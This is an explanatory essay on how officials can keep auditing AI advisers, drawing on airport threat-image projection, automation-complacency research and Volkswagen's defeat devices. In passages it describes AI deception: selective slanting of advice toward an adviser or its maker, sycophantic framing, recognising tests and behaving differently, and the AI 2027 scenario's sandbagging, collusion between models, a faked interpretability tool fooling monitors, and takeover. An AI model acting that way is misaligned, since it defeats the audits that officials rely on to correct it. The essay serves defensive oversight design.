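# How officials can keep auditing an AI adviser with a strong record

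## Why an adviser that is usually right becomes hard to audit

Governments have begun to take advice from AI systems. An AI adviser is a system whose forecasts or recommendations officials use to make decisions, such as whether to renew a contract, how many vaccine doses to order, or how to prepare for what a rival state will probably do next spring. Its advice can be wrong or slanted, so officials need a way to audit it. An audit is a check that could reveal either fault, made by someone who does not rely on the adviser's word. Asking the adviser whether it is sure is not an audit, and neither is a review that would have passed any advice.

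If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong and an official carefully reviews ten a week, she will find a mistake about once every ten weeks. The rest of her reviews will confirm that the adviser was right, so checking starts to look like wasted work, both to her and to her employer. Her attention drifts, because people check a machine less when it rarely fails, an effect psychologists call automation complacency. Eventually she may slide into deference, acting on advice because of who gives it, without checking its content. She also loses the skills she needs to check it. Someone who has not worked out a revenue forecast by hand for five years will find it hard to notice that one looks odd, and her younger colleagues may never have worked one out.

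Most people defer to their pharmacist, and they are mostly right to. Deferring to an AI adviser with a strong record is also reasonable as long as its new advice resembles the advice behind that record, but the most important advice may not.

### Accurate, honest, and open to checking

An audit can put three different questions. Is the adviser accurate? Is it honest on the matters that count? Can officials still tell?

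Accuracy is how often the advice turns out right over many cases. Forecasting tournaments, where AI systems now compete with people, measure it. Honesty matters most on the few subjects where a slanted answer would benefit someone, whether the adviser itself, the company behind it or an intruder who has tampered with it. Whether officials can still tell depends on whether any of them would recognise a bad answer.

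A good record is evidence of accuracy but of very little else, because an adviser can be accurate on most matters and slant its advice on a few important ones (selective distortion). Suppose a finance ministry has used the same adviser for three years to predict tax receipts and bond prices, with excellent results. The minister asks whether the ministry should switch to a competing system. The adviser accurately describes the migration costs, the security review and the danger of disruption in budget season, but gives only one line to the risk of depending on one supplier. The minister stays with the current system. The reply contained no false statements and no forecast that anyone could later mark as wrong.

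Such a slant is hard to detect. If the adviser slants five of 1,000 pieces of advice, its score would be 99.5% even if someone later marked all five as errors. An honest adviser that made five random mistakes would have the same score. A reviewer who checks 50 pieces at random has a little under one chance in four of drawing at least one of the slanted five, and she would still have to recognize what is wrong with it.

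Large decisions are also hard to audit because their results arrive late or in a form nobody can interpret. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a £3.7 billion reform of probation, the supervision of offenders outside prison, which the British Ministry of Justice launched in 2014. The ministry paid 21 private companies by results, but reoffending data took two years to arrive, and no one could attribute them to any single company. An AI adviser that had recommended the scheme would have kept its strong record for years afterwards.

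Mild slants in AI advice are already measurable. In an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a language model framed its advice to favour whatever the participant was already inclined to do. This flatters the user and has no obvious benefit for the adviser, so it is very different from deliberate scheming. But counting correct forecasts would not reveal it, because the slant is in framing and emphasis.

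People who trust AI advice also do not automatically defer to it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a charitable donation after talking to an AI chatbot, after talking to another person, or with no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the groups. However, the study covered a conversation about one donation with an adviser that had no long record, and the worry about officials is mostly about how years of good results affect them.

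### A fictional adviser that nobody can check

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, AI Futures Project, April 2025) takes the problem to its extreme. It is a fictional timeline of a company called OpenBrain and its successive models, with two alternative endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as a plausible forecast and concede that much of it is guesswork.

By the autumn of 2027 in the story, OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, a model that does AI research better than people do and is secretly working against the company. One warning sign is that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when a weaker model adds random noise to it, as though it had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. A whistleblower leaks a memo, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using the system.

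In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain has Agents 2, 3 and 4 monitor Agent-5, but Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete, Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, and Agent-5 itself designed much of the monitoring. Agent-5 also costs less to run than Agents 3 and 4, and the company finds it hard to justify paying more for a less capable model, so Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, though it is hopelessly outclassed.

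Agent-5 also builds a fake interpretability tool, which supposedly reads a model's thinking from its internal workings. A tool that did this well would be very useful for audits. The fake one gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are benign. The selective distortion is now in the auditor's tool rather than in the advice. A careful auditor who tried the tool on cases with known answers would approve it.

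In the scenario AI 2027, Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get direct access to Agent-5 in December 2027. Within a few months, most senior officials trust its advice and would find losing it crippling. Those who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. A few critics point out that Agent-5 "arguably downplays arguments for actions that would go against its interests". They say "arguably" because their evidence is circumstantial, and everyone else dismisses them because earlier predictions of AI disaster have not come true. By mid-2028 the authorities accept almost all of its recommendations. In 2030 a successor system kills nearly all of humanity.

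In the slowdown ending, the same vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 had used to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They take frozen copies of the model from different weeks, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its past research. At first the copies agree. Each says the work is too complicated for humans and gives an impenetrable explanation, a response simple enough for every copy to come up with independently. When the researchers press for details, the copies contradict one another because they have no shared story to rely on. The team then uses a lie detector trained on Agent-4's earlier lies to help work out what the model had been hiding, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

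A story cannot show that real systems will behave like this, or that the questioning would work. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that scheming like Agent-4's would go uncaught. The two endings also differ in more than the method of audit. In the slowdown ending, the researchers question Agent-4 before the far stronger Agent-5 exists, and they are specialists who know enough to ask difficult follow-up questions. The discoveries they extract are difficult, but humans can still understand them. Even so, comparing isolated copies is attractive for an auditor who is weaker than the adviser, because a person can see that two accounts contradict each other without knowing which is true.

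### How far governments had gone by late 2026

Real use of AI advice is patchier and more mundane than in the story, but it has advanced quickly. In the United States it is furthest along in intelligence. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and other imagery, described reports that "no human hands" had touched. Breaking Defense reported in *'No human hands'* that the agency puts a standard label on them so that commanders, the defense secretary and the president know what they are reading and can ask further questions. The label shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only sent the product out. This is a sensible measure, but an audit still requires someone with the time and knowledge to ask those questions.

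On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written with no human involvement. Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, and officers managing whole teams of AI agents within a decade. He said the co-workers will not do the analysts' thinking, but will help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards (Government Executive, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*). That distinction is hard to maintain, because key judgments are the conclusions of an assessment and often the part that a busy reader reads.

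An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, says that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. It adds that analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite such work, and that basic questions remain open, including how much confidence a machine-generated insight deserves.

The United Arab Emirates has come closest to giving ministers a literal AI adviser. In September 2026 it launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, assess their impact and offer recommendations around the clock, according to *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (Khaleej Times, 2026). The cabinet also approved a system for issuing decisions with the support of the same technology. In *Emirati experts* (2026), published by the state news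 agency WAM, local specialists insisted the advisers would not replace human judgement. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, said the advisers' growing role called for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability.

Britain has had the loudest argument over AI in government. In April, the New Statesman investigation *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reported that AI was summarising ministers' briefings and that text from a language model had ended up in an act of parliament. Thirteen days later Seema Malhotra, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in a written answer that her department used AI for research and administrative tasks but not to draft policy advice (Parallel Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026). On 2 December the Telegraph published an analysis of 260 government documents from the previous four months, using Pangram, a program that estimates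 how much of a text an AI wrote. According to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, it found that 7% of the documents were wholly or partly AI-written. One defence ministry report scored 85%, and some Foreign Office and environment papers scored over 70%.

Those figures do not prove Malhotra wrong, because a published paper is different from private advice to a minister, and detectors struggle to tell text that AI drafted from text that AI only polished. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not dispute the practice. Lynch reported in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* that Narayan said the share of AI text was the wrong thing to look at, and that he wanted officials to leave basic research and writing to machines so that they could concentrate on judgment.

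His defence assumes that people can hand off the writing without losing their judgment. *Is AI writing taking over Westminster?*, an Economist article that appeared in Mint, argues instead that writing tightens a writer's arguments and that AI prose hides sloppy thinking. If that is right, an official who only edits machine drafts loses one of her usual chances to find flaws in the case.

The Irish finance department's interim strategy bars the use of AI to generate memos for government or ministerial speeches, according to The Irish Times' *Government departments are using AI* (2026). The enterprise department allows AI for research, first drafts and decision support, and holds staff wholly responsible for the result. But holding staff responsible for an error does not give them a way to find it.

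Outsiders have trouble seeing how much officials rely on AI. For *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. Detected AI writing was near zero in all ten in 2021, but by 2026 four showed statistically significant signs of it. The American sources closest to AI policymaking showed none, while two of the strongest Chinese signals came from the internet regulator and the science ministry. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that detectors are brittle and may reveal more about clerical routine than about what senior people rely on. American agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses are exempt, so the inventories omit much of the most important advice.

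### Four practices, and what they cost

Four practices might help officials keep auditing the adviser. The first is hidden testing, in which auditors mix held-out questions and honeypots into the adviser's ordinary work. Held-out questions are ones whose answers the auditor knows and the adviser has had no chance to learn, and honeypots are staged situations in which slanted advice would seem advantageous and likely to go unnoticed. The second is scoring every forecast, which means recording each prediction in advance and grading it when the outcome arrives, so that nobody can pick out the successes afterwards. The third is requiring checkable reasoning, so that the adviser must supply the steps behind a recommendation in a form that others can verify without trusting it. The fourth is mandatory adversarial review, in which a person or another system looks for faults in high-stakes advice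 before anyone acts on it.

Scoring mainly tests the adviser's accuracy, while honeypots and adversarial review test its honesty. All of these practices need people who can still recognise a bad answer, or a way to work without them. That is harder if the adviser is superhuman, meaning better than the best human experts at the task. Britain's AI Security Institute raised the general worry in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read it out to MPs in November 2026. The institute believes, though it is highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, as LBC reported in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

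Checking also takes time, and an official looking for further savings will notice that time first. According to government figures in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a British in-house AI tool called Consult took about two hours and £240 to group more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry by theme. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. The tool was still good value, since the government estimates that using the same approach across departments could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year.

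Agencies that compete with foreign rivals feel the pressure more strongly. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology, because none exists, and had to move fast and correct course as it went. He added that only people can decide which path to follow. But the agency can correct course only if it notices its errors.

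A more serious objection is that audits may lead officials to reject good advice. The probation reform illustrates the harm that ignoring a sound warning can do. Gilbert records that the ministry went ahead without a pilot and over the objections of probation staff. It had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. The ministry was not auditing an AI, so the case shows how large the loss could be but not how often audits would cause one.

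Arithmetic suggests that an adviser becomes harder to audit as it improves. Suppose a reviewer objects to 90% of bad recommendations and, by mistake, to 10% of good ones. If the adviser is wrong one time in five, then out of 1,000 recommendations she objects to 180 bad ones and 80 good ones, so most of her objections are sound. If the adviser is wrong one time in a hundred, she objects to 9 bad ones and 99 good ones. Her skill is the same, but more than nine in ten of her objections are now mistaken, which gives her colleagues some reason to stop listening to her.

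That calculation treats every error as equally harmful. An adviser that distorts its advice selectively concentrates the harm in a few decisions, where one slanted recommendation can do more damage than a hundred needless delays. For those decisions, a reviewer who is usually wrong can still be worth employing, provided her objection prompts a second look at the advice and does not overturn it by itself.

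## Airport X-ray screening and planted threats that test the human checkers

An employer who keeps a reviewer for a few important decisions needs to know how many bad recommendations she would catch. The employer can learn little about this from her ordinary work, because an adviser with a strong record makes too few mistakes to test her on. Airports have the same problem. A screener can check luggage X-rays for years without a bomb appearing in any of them, and nobody can tell from those years whether she would have noticed one.

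Many airports therefore plant fictitious weapons in the X-ray images, a technique called threat image projection. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked at one European airport. The software holds about 1,000 X-ray pictures of guns, knives, bombs and other banned items. It adds one of them, at a random position, to the image of roughly three bags in every hundred. If the screener suspects a weapon, she presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, it disappears and she examines the bag again, because it might also contain a real one. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. A screener who misses a planted weapon also gets a message, and the software logs every result.

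A screener's score is the percentage of planted weapons that she catches. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score too low, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Planting weapons also makes them less rare, and rarity itself makes people miss things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects, a rough imitation of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep answering "nothing there", and keep being right, start to give up the search sooner.

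Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. People may miss particular kinds of target even more often than the overall target rate suggests. In a baggage-search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one brief in a hundred contains an error, any one type of error could easily appear in fewer than 0.15% of briefs.

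Researchers dispute the cause, which affects how far the finding applies to officials. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar search for tools, but gave half of their 20 volunteers a key that reversed their previous answer. When 2% of the images contained a tool, volunteers without the key missed 31% of the tools and those with it missed 10%. Many had seen the tool but pressed the wrong button too fast. They took under three seconds per image, much less time than an official takes to read a brief.

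Reading medical scans is closer to her work. Fleck and Mitroff cite a radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy, but *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists several later experiments that did find an effect with mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. So working more slowly probably does not remove the effect, though nobody seems to have measured it for policy briefs.

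### Whether planted images help

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of planted targets in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students looked for a letter T among L shapes, and one ordinary screen in ten contained a T. Becker and colleagues then mixed in 50 extra screens that each contained a T, and they circled it after the student answered. The students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, and false alarms stayed rare.

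In a second experiment, the students had to look for either a T or an O. When all the planted letters were of one kind, the students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain this by showing that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often. Planting letters raised their overall detection rate from 68% to 76%. They examined no more of the screen than before, but their expectations led them to look in better places.

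Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. A ministry should probably plant errors mainly to measure its reviewers, and treat sharper attention as a possible bonus.

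Planted images measure screeners' performance reasonably well. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years, and compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people carried real banned items in their baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted ones, so a screener who catches 90% of planted weapons will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

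It also takes many planted images to score one person. At first, each screener had to see 93 of them in half a year before the scores separated good screeners from poor ones reasonably well. Four years later, each had to see 189, because the average score had risen and most screeners were bunched near the top, which made them harder to tell apart. Buser and colleagues could not determine whether the screeners had become better at the job or had got to know the pictures. They recommend replacing the easiest pictures once the average score approaches 90%.

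Some planted weapons also look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that about one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. The effect on scores was small. Without the misaligned weapons, the miss rate at the airport studied would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Officials checking an AI adviser's briefs may find fakes easier to recognise than screeners do, because a planted sentence has to match the style of the brief around it.

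### What a reliable machine does to the person checking it

The screeners in these studies searched the images themselves. An official reviewing AI advice is checking a machine that has already done the work, which creates a risk of automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this effect in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers in a simple flight simulation had to steer and manage fuel while an automated system watched for faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant system were catching far fewer of its failures than those with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures under either system. Officials always have other work to do, and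 an adviser with a strong record resembles the constant system.

Letting people see the machine fail helps somewhat. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only seen it work. They still did not check everything they should have, and the people who checked least were the most likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

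Complacency can pass in an afternoon, but a lost skill takes much longer to recover. The closest evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. A study of several medical centres by Budzyń and colleagues, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in 2025, measured how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that the rate fell from 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced AI-assisted detection to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth. But the study was observational, so it cannot show whether the doctors lost skill, made less effort when the machine was off, or saw later patients who had fewer adenomas to find.

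Aviation has a longer record with automation. Gan and Gan cite simulator research in which pilots who relied on automation retained their ability to control the aircraft better than the mental skills needed for manual flying. This is bad news for officials, because their skills are nearly all mental. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government inspectors found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

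### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Gan and Gan built a model of how skill gets lost even when managers see it coming. Their organization has human reviewers and an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. In a ministry, the checker is whatever software officials lean on when they review advice, and often that will be the adviser itself. The model measures how well reviewers can tell bad cases from sound ones by a standard quantity in psychology:

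d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose reviewers catch half of all errors and wrongly object to 5% of sound cases. Then z(50%) is 0, z(5%) is −1.645, and d′ is 1.645. With the checker running, they catch 91.1% of errors, and d′ rises to 2.993.

Squared d′ values can be added and subtracted. The squared value is 2.71 without the checker and 8.96 with it, so the checker contributes 6.25. People without special training would contribute 0.25 of the 2.71, and trained skill accounts for the other 2.46. Skill decays unless the organization pays for practice and training.

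When the checker is good, a little extra skill prevents few additional errors, so the organization buys less of it. Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differ only in the quality of their checker:

| Quality of checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
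| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model, not from measurements. They are striking because the managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error, yet the best checker still saves them money overall.

The result requires human skill to add something even while the checker works, and to add less as the checker improves. The second condition holds in the model if reviewers are allowed to wrongly object to more than about 2.3% of sound cases, or if the checker catches at least half of the errors without help from reviewers' trained skill. This condition can fail in practice because some tools make an expert more useful.

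The model also assumes that everyone notices when the checker fails, so that retraining starts at once, and that errors do not depend on how good the reviewers are. Both assumptions would be false for an adviser that slants its advice. Nobody would announce an outage, so the ministry would have no reason to start retraining, and the slant might well appear where the reviewers were weakest. For that adviser, the fourth column of the table is more relevant than the fifth.

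A ministry also cannot rely on a promise to retrain people once a problem appears. Gan and Gan give an example in which reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The reviewers must start with about 37% more skill than the required minimum to stay above it until the training takes effect.

### A ministry that plants errors in its own briefs

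Gan and Gan propose using seeded errors to measure how much skill reviewers have left. These are known mistakes of a chosen type, planted in cases that someone has otherwise verified. Gan and Gan would also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

Suppose a ministry has 20 officials who each review ten AI-written briefs a week, or about 9,200 a year in total. Two auditors from a separate office plant errors in 280 of these, about 3%, which is close to the airport's rate. They also verify another 280 and leave them unaltered to count false alarms. If each brief takes three hours to verify, the 560 briefs take 1,680 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job.

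Each official would meet only 14 planted errors a year. At the airport, it took about 100 planted threats to get a usable score for one person, and an official would need about seven years to meet that many errors. So the ministry can score the team, both overall and on each type of error, but it should not judge individuals this way. If it needs individual scores, it can set an annual exam.

The planted errors should be the kind that would change a decision. The auditors might use the wrong base year, reverse the sign of a growth rate, or cite a report that does not support the claim. They should also plant omissions. To imitate the slanted reply the finance minister got about switching systems, the auditors take a sound brief on the same question and delete the paragraph about depending on one supplier.

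Everyone in the team knows the scheme exists and roughly how often errors appear. Only the auditors and one senior official outside the team know which briefs have been altered. The altered copy stays inside the review software, which blocks forwarding and printing. As soon as the reviewing official gives her verdict, the software shows her the planted error and replaces the copy with the verified original, which she then reviews from scratch. Nothing goes to the minister's office unless it matches the auditors' clean version. Urgent briefs are exempt, and the auditors withdraw any altered copy she has not finished reviewing within two days. She might still repeat a false figure to a colleague, which is a good reason to keep the period short.

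The second review guards against the risk that an official relaxes after finding the planted error in a brief, even though the adviser may have made another. Buser and colleagues warn of a similar risk at airports, where screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing.

The ministry also needs to decide in advance which catch rate will trigger retraining. If it plants 70 errors a quarter and wants its officials to catch 80% of them, it could retrain the team after any quarter with a catch rate below 70%, or fewer than 49 catches. If the planted errors are about equally hard to catch, a team with a true rate of 80% would trigger retraining by chance about once in 60 quarters. A team that had slipped to 60% would trigger it in more than nine quarters out of ten.

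Retraining should focus on the types of error that people missed. The ministry could also borrow a rule from American nuclear power. Gan and Gan note that reactor operators there must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume.

### Writing down a view before seeing the advice

An official can also practise by reaching her own conclusion before seeing the AI's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

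Suppose an official has to record her own forecast and her two main reasons for it before she opens the adviser's. She expects tax receipts to come in £4 billion below plan, and the adviser predicts £1 billion above. She can change her mind, but she has to record why. After a year, her manager can see how often she switched to the adviser's figure and whether her reasons had to do with receipts. If she switched every time and wrote "the model is usually right", her manager can see that she was deferring to the adviser. When the receipts arrive, the ministry can also grade her first estimate, which lets it measure her unaided skill without planting errors.

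Giving a first view takes time, because the official is redoing work that the ministry bought the adviser to do. Busy officials will also enter any number that gets them to the next screen. Requiring a first view only on perhaps one brief in ten, chosen at random, and on every high-stakes decision would limit the work and give officials less reason to treat it as a formality.

If the adviser is superhuman, the official's first view will usually be the worse one when they disagree. She should then defer more often, and the record will mostly document her errors. Recording her view first would still keep her in practice and show what she believed before the adviser could persuade her.

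### Errors too subtle for anyone to plant

Gan and Gan acknowledge that seeded errors only measure how well checkers detect the types of error that someone thought to seed. This problem is worse with a superhuman adviser. Suppose it forecasts demand for a drug from 400 variables and gets the interaction between two of them wrong. No one in the health ministry could have invented that error, or confirmed that it was an error if a colleague pointed it out.

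A low score on planted errors is still informative, because officials who miss a reversed sign are very unlikely to find a faulty interaction among 400 variables. A high score is much weaker evidence, since it could mean only that they are good at catching the mistakes people make. The airport's screeners did worse on real items than on planted ones, even though both were ordinary guns, knives and bombs. The gap could be far larger when the real errors are of a different kind from the planted ones.

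Auditors can make the planted errors harder to spot by reusing the adviser's own past mistakes, once results have exposed them, or by having another AI system write errors that no official could. Suppose a verified brief estimates that a 10% price rise will cut demand by 3%. The second system changes this to 5% and reworks every later figure to agree. The auditors might never have spotted the change, but they have the original, so they know the altered brief is wrong. They can therefore test people on errors harder than people can write, but only on subjects that people can check, because someone first had to verify the original.

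By planting errors of graded difficulty, the ministry can find out which kinds its reviewers can't reliably catch. They might catch 95% of reversed signs, 60% of missing risks and 8% of reworked estimates. If they also object to 7% of sound briefs, they are barely doing better than chance on the reworked estimates, and their approval of such a figure does not count as an audit. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends partly on how detectable the errors are, and for some errors no amount of retraining will be enough. When an organization's own people can't catch an error in time, Gan and Gan suggest finding a second, independent source of evidence, bringing in outside experts, or delaying the decision if it can safely wait.

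## Emissions testing and the problem of an adviser that recognises its tests

Besides planting errors to test the people who check the adviser, auditors can test the adviser itself by hiding questions they know how to mark among its ordinary work. If the adviser could tell those questions from real requests, it might answer them honestly and still slant its advice to the minister. Good test results would not reveal this, just as passed emissions tests did not reveal Volkswagen's cheating to car regulators.

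### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

In the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) polices car emissions, Volkswagen and its sister brands sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that could detect an emissions test. In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody steers it. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reported that the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. When the readings matched a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

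Routine checks missed this for years. Yacobucci (2015) explained to Congress, in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, that manufacturers had to test cars again after production and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory, but neither programme showed a problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by measuring emissions from two Volkswagen diesels and a BMW diesel on ordinary roads for a nonprofit group. The BMW met its emissions targets, which showed that a diesel could pass on the road without a defeat device.

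Regulators then changed their tests. Bunker (2015) warned carmakers in a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, that the agency might test any vehicle under conditions that could be expected in normal driving, in addition to the standard cycles. The European Union, which began working on road tests in 2007, has required new models to pass one since September 2017. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports road measurements of 117 cars. All of the roughly 90 approved under the new rules stayed within the road limits, which are looser than the laboratory ones. Most of the older diesels far exceeded their limits.

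But carmakers can also tune a car to a road test. The rules set the test's conditions, such as temperature, altitude and driving style. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) warned that emissions might stay high outside those conditions, and suggested testing cars beyond them too.

### A defeat device in an adviser

American law calls software like Volkswagen's a defeat device. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the term to AI models that meet three conditions. Some feature of the input must distinguish tests from real use. The model must change its behaviour in response to that feature, without the model or its operator declaring it. And the change must make the model look better in tests:

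average score in tests − average score in real use ≥ Δ, where Δ > 0

Suppose a finance ministry's adviser explains the danger of depending on one supplier whenever a question looks like an exam, but mentions it in only one line when the question comes from the minister's office. No exam could catch this selective distortion. The exam-like format would be the distinguishing feature, the missing explanation would be the concealed change, and the gap would be the difference in honesty scores between the two kinds of question.

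An adviser that openly refuses a request because it suspects a trick does not have a defeat device, since it has concealed nothing. Neither does one that only does worse on unfamiliar questions. If a ministry finds that its adviser scores 95% in tests and 85% in use, the gap does not by itself show a defeat device, because the tests may just have been easy.

Ferrara's definition does not require anyone to have intended the deception. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software, but a model might develop similar behaviour in training, because its training data includes a great deal about tests and training rewards answers that evaluators like. Ferrara treats this as a working hypothesis and acknowledges disputes over the experiments behind it. If he is right, a model could contain a defeat device that nobody at the company knows about, so questioning staff would not uncover it.

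### Writing questions that the auditor can mark

A ministry's archive is the easiest source of held-out questions. Auditors can take an old decision about vaccine orders, give the adviser only the papers officials had that day, and compare its forecast of demand with what happened. The outcome must be one that the ministry never published or that came after the adviser's training. Britain's probation reform would make a poor question, because the training data of any model trained on the news probably includes how it ended.

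Auditors can also create new questions by finding out something nobody else knows. They might count the masks in 40 warehouses, keep the totals secret, and ask the adviser to estimate them from delivery records. A statistics office could use a figure it has collected but not yet released, if the adviser runs on a system secure enough to receive the question. These questions cost more, but their answers do not depend on an official's opinion.

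Neither method is good at detecting a slant towards the adviser's own maker. Auditors can test for this with matched pairs, which are two requests that differ only in whether a particular answer would serve the adviser or its maker. For example, both might ask whether to renew a software contract, with the same price, service record and security report, but with the adviser's maker as the supplier in one and a rival in the other. The auditors can check whether the advice changes without knowing whether renewal is wise.

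Reviewers who do not know which version they are reading could rate how strongly each reply favours renewal. If the adviser is neutral, its maker should get the higher rating in about half of the pairs. In 100 pairs without ties, there would be about a 3% chance of its maker getting the higher rating in 60 or more, and less than a 0.01% chance of 70 or more. The ministry should put the same pairs to systems from other companies. If they favour the same supplier, the preference may reflect the supplier's reputation and not the adviser's loyalty.

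Ferrara proposes a related method for finding what triggers a change in a model's behaviour. The auditor keeps the task the same and varies one cue at a time, such as the format of the question, the identity of the person asking, or signs of monitoring. If the behaviour changes substantially for only one cue, the model is probably reacting to that cue. Ferrara has not yet tried the method in an experiment, and it would miss any cue that nobody thought to vary.

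Auditors could turn the contract question into a honeypot by adding a temptation, such as a note that the minister will sign tonight without the usual review. A matched control would use a note that the review will go ahead. If the adviser favours its maker only when it expects no review, that is much stronger evidence of dishonesty than if it favours its maker in both cases.

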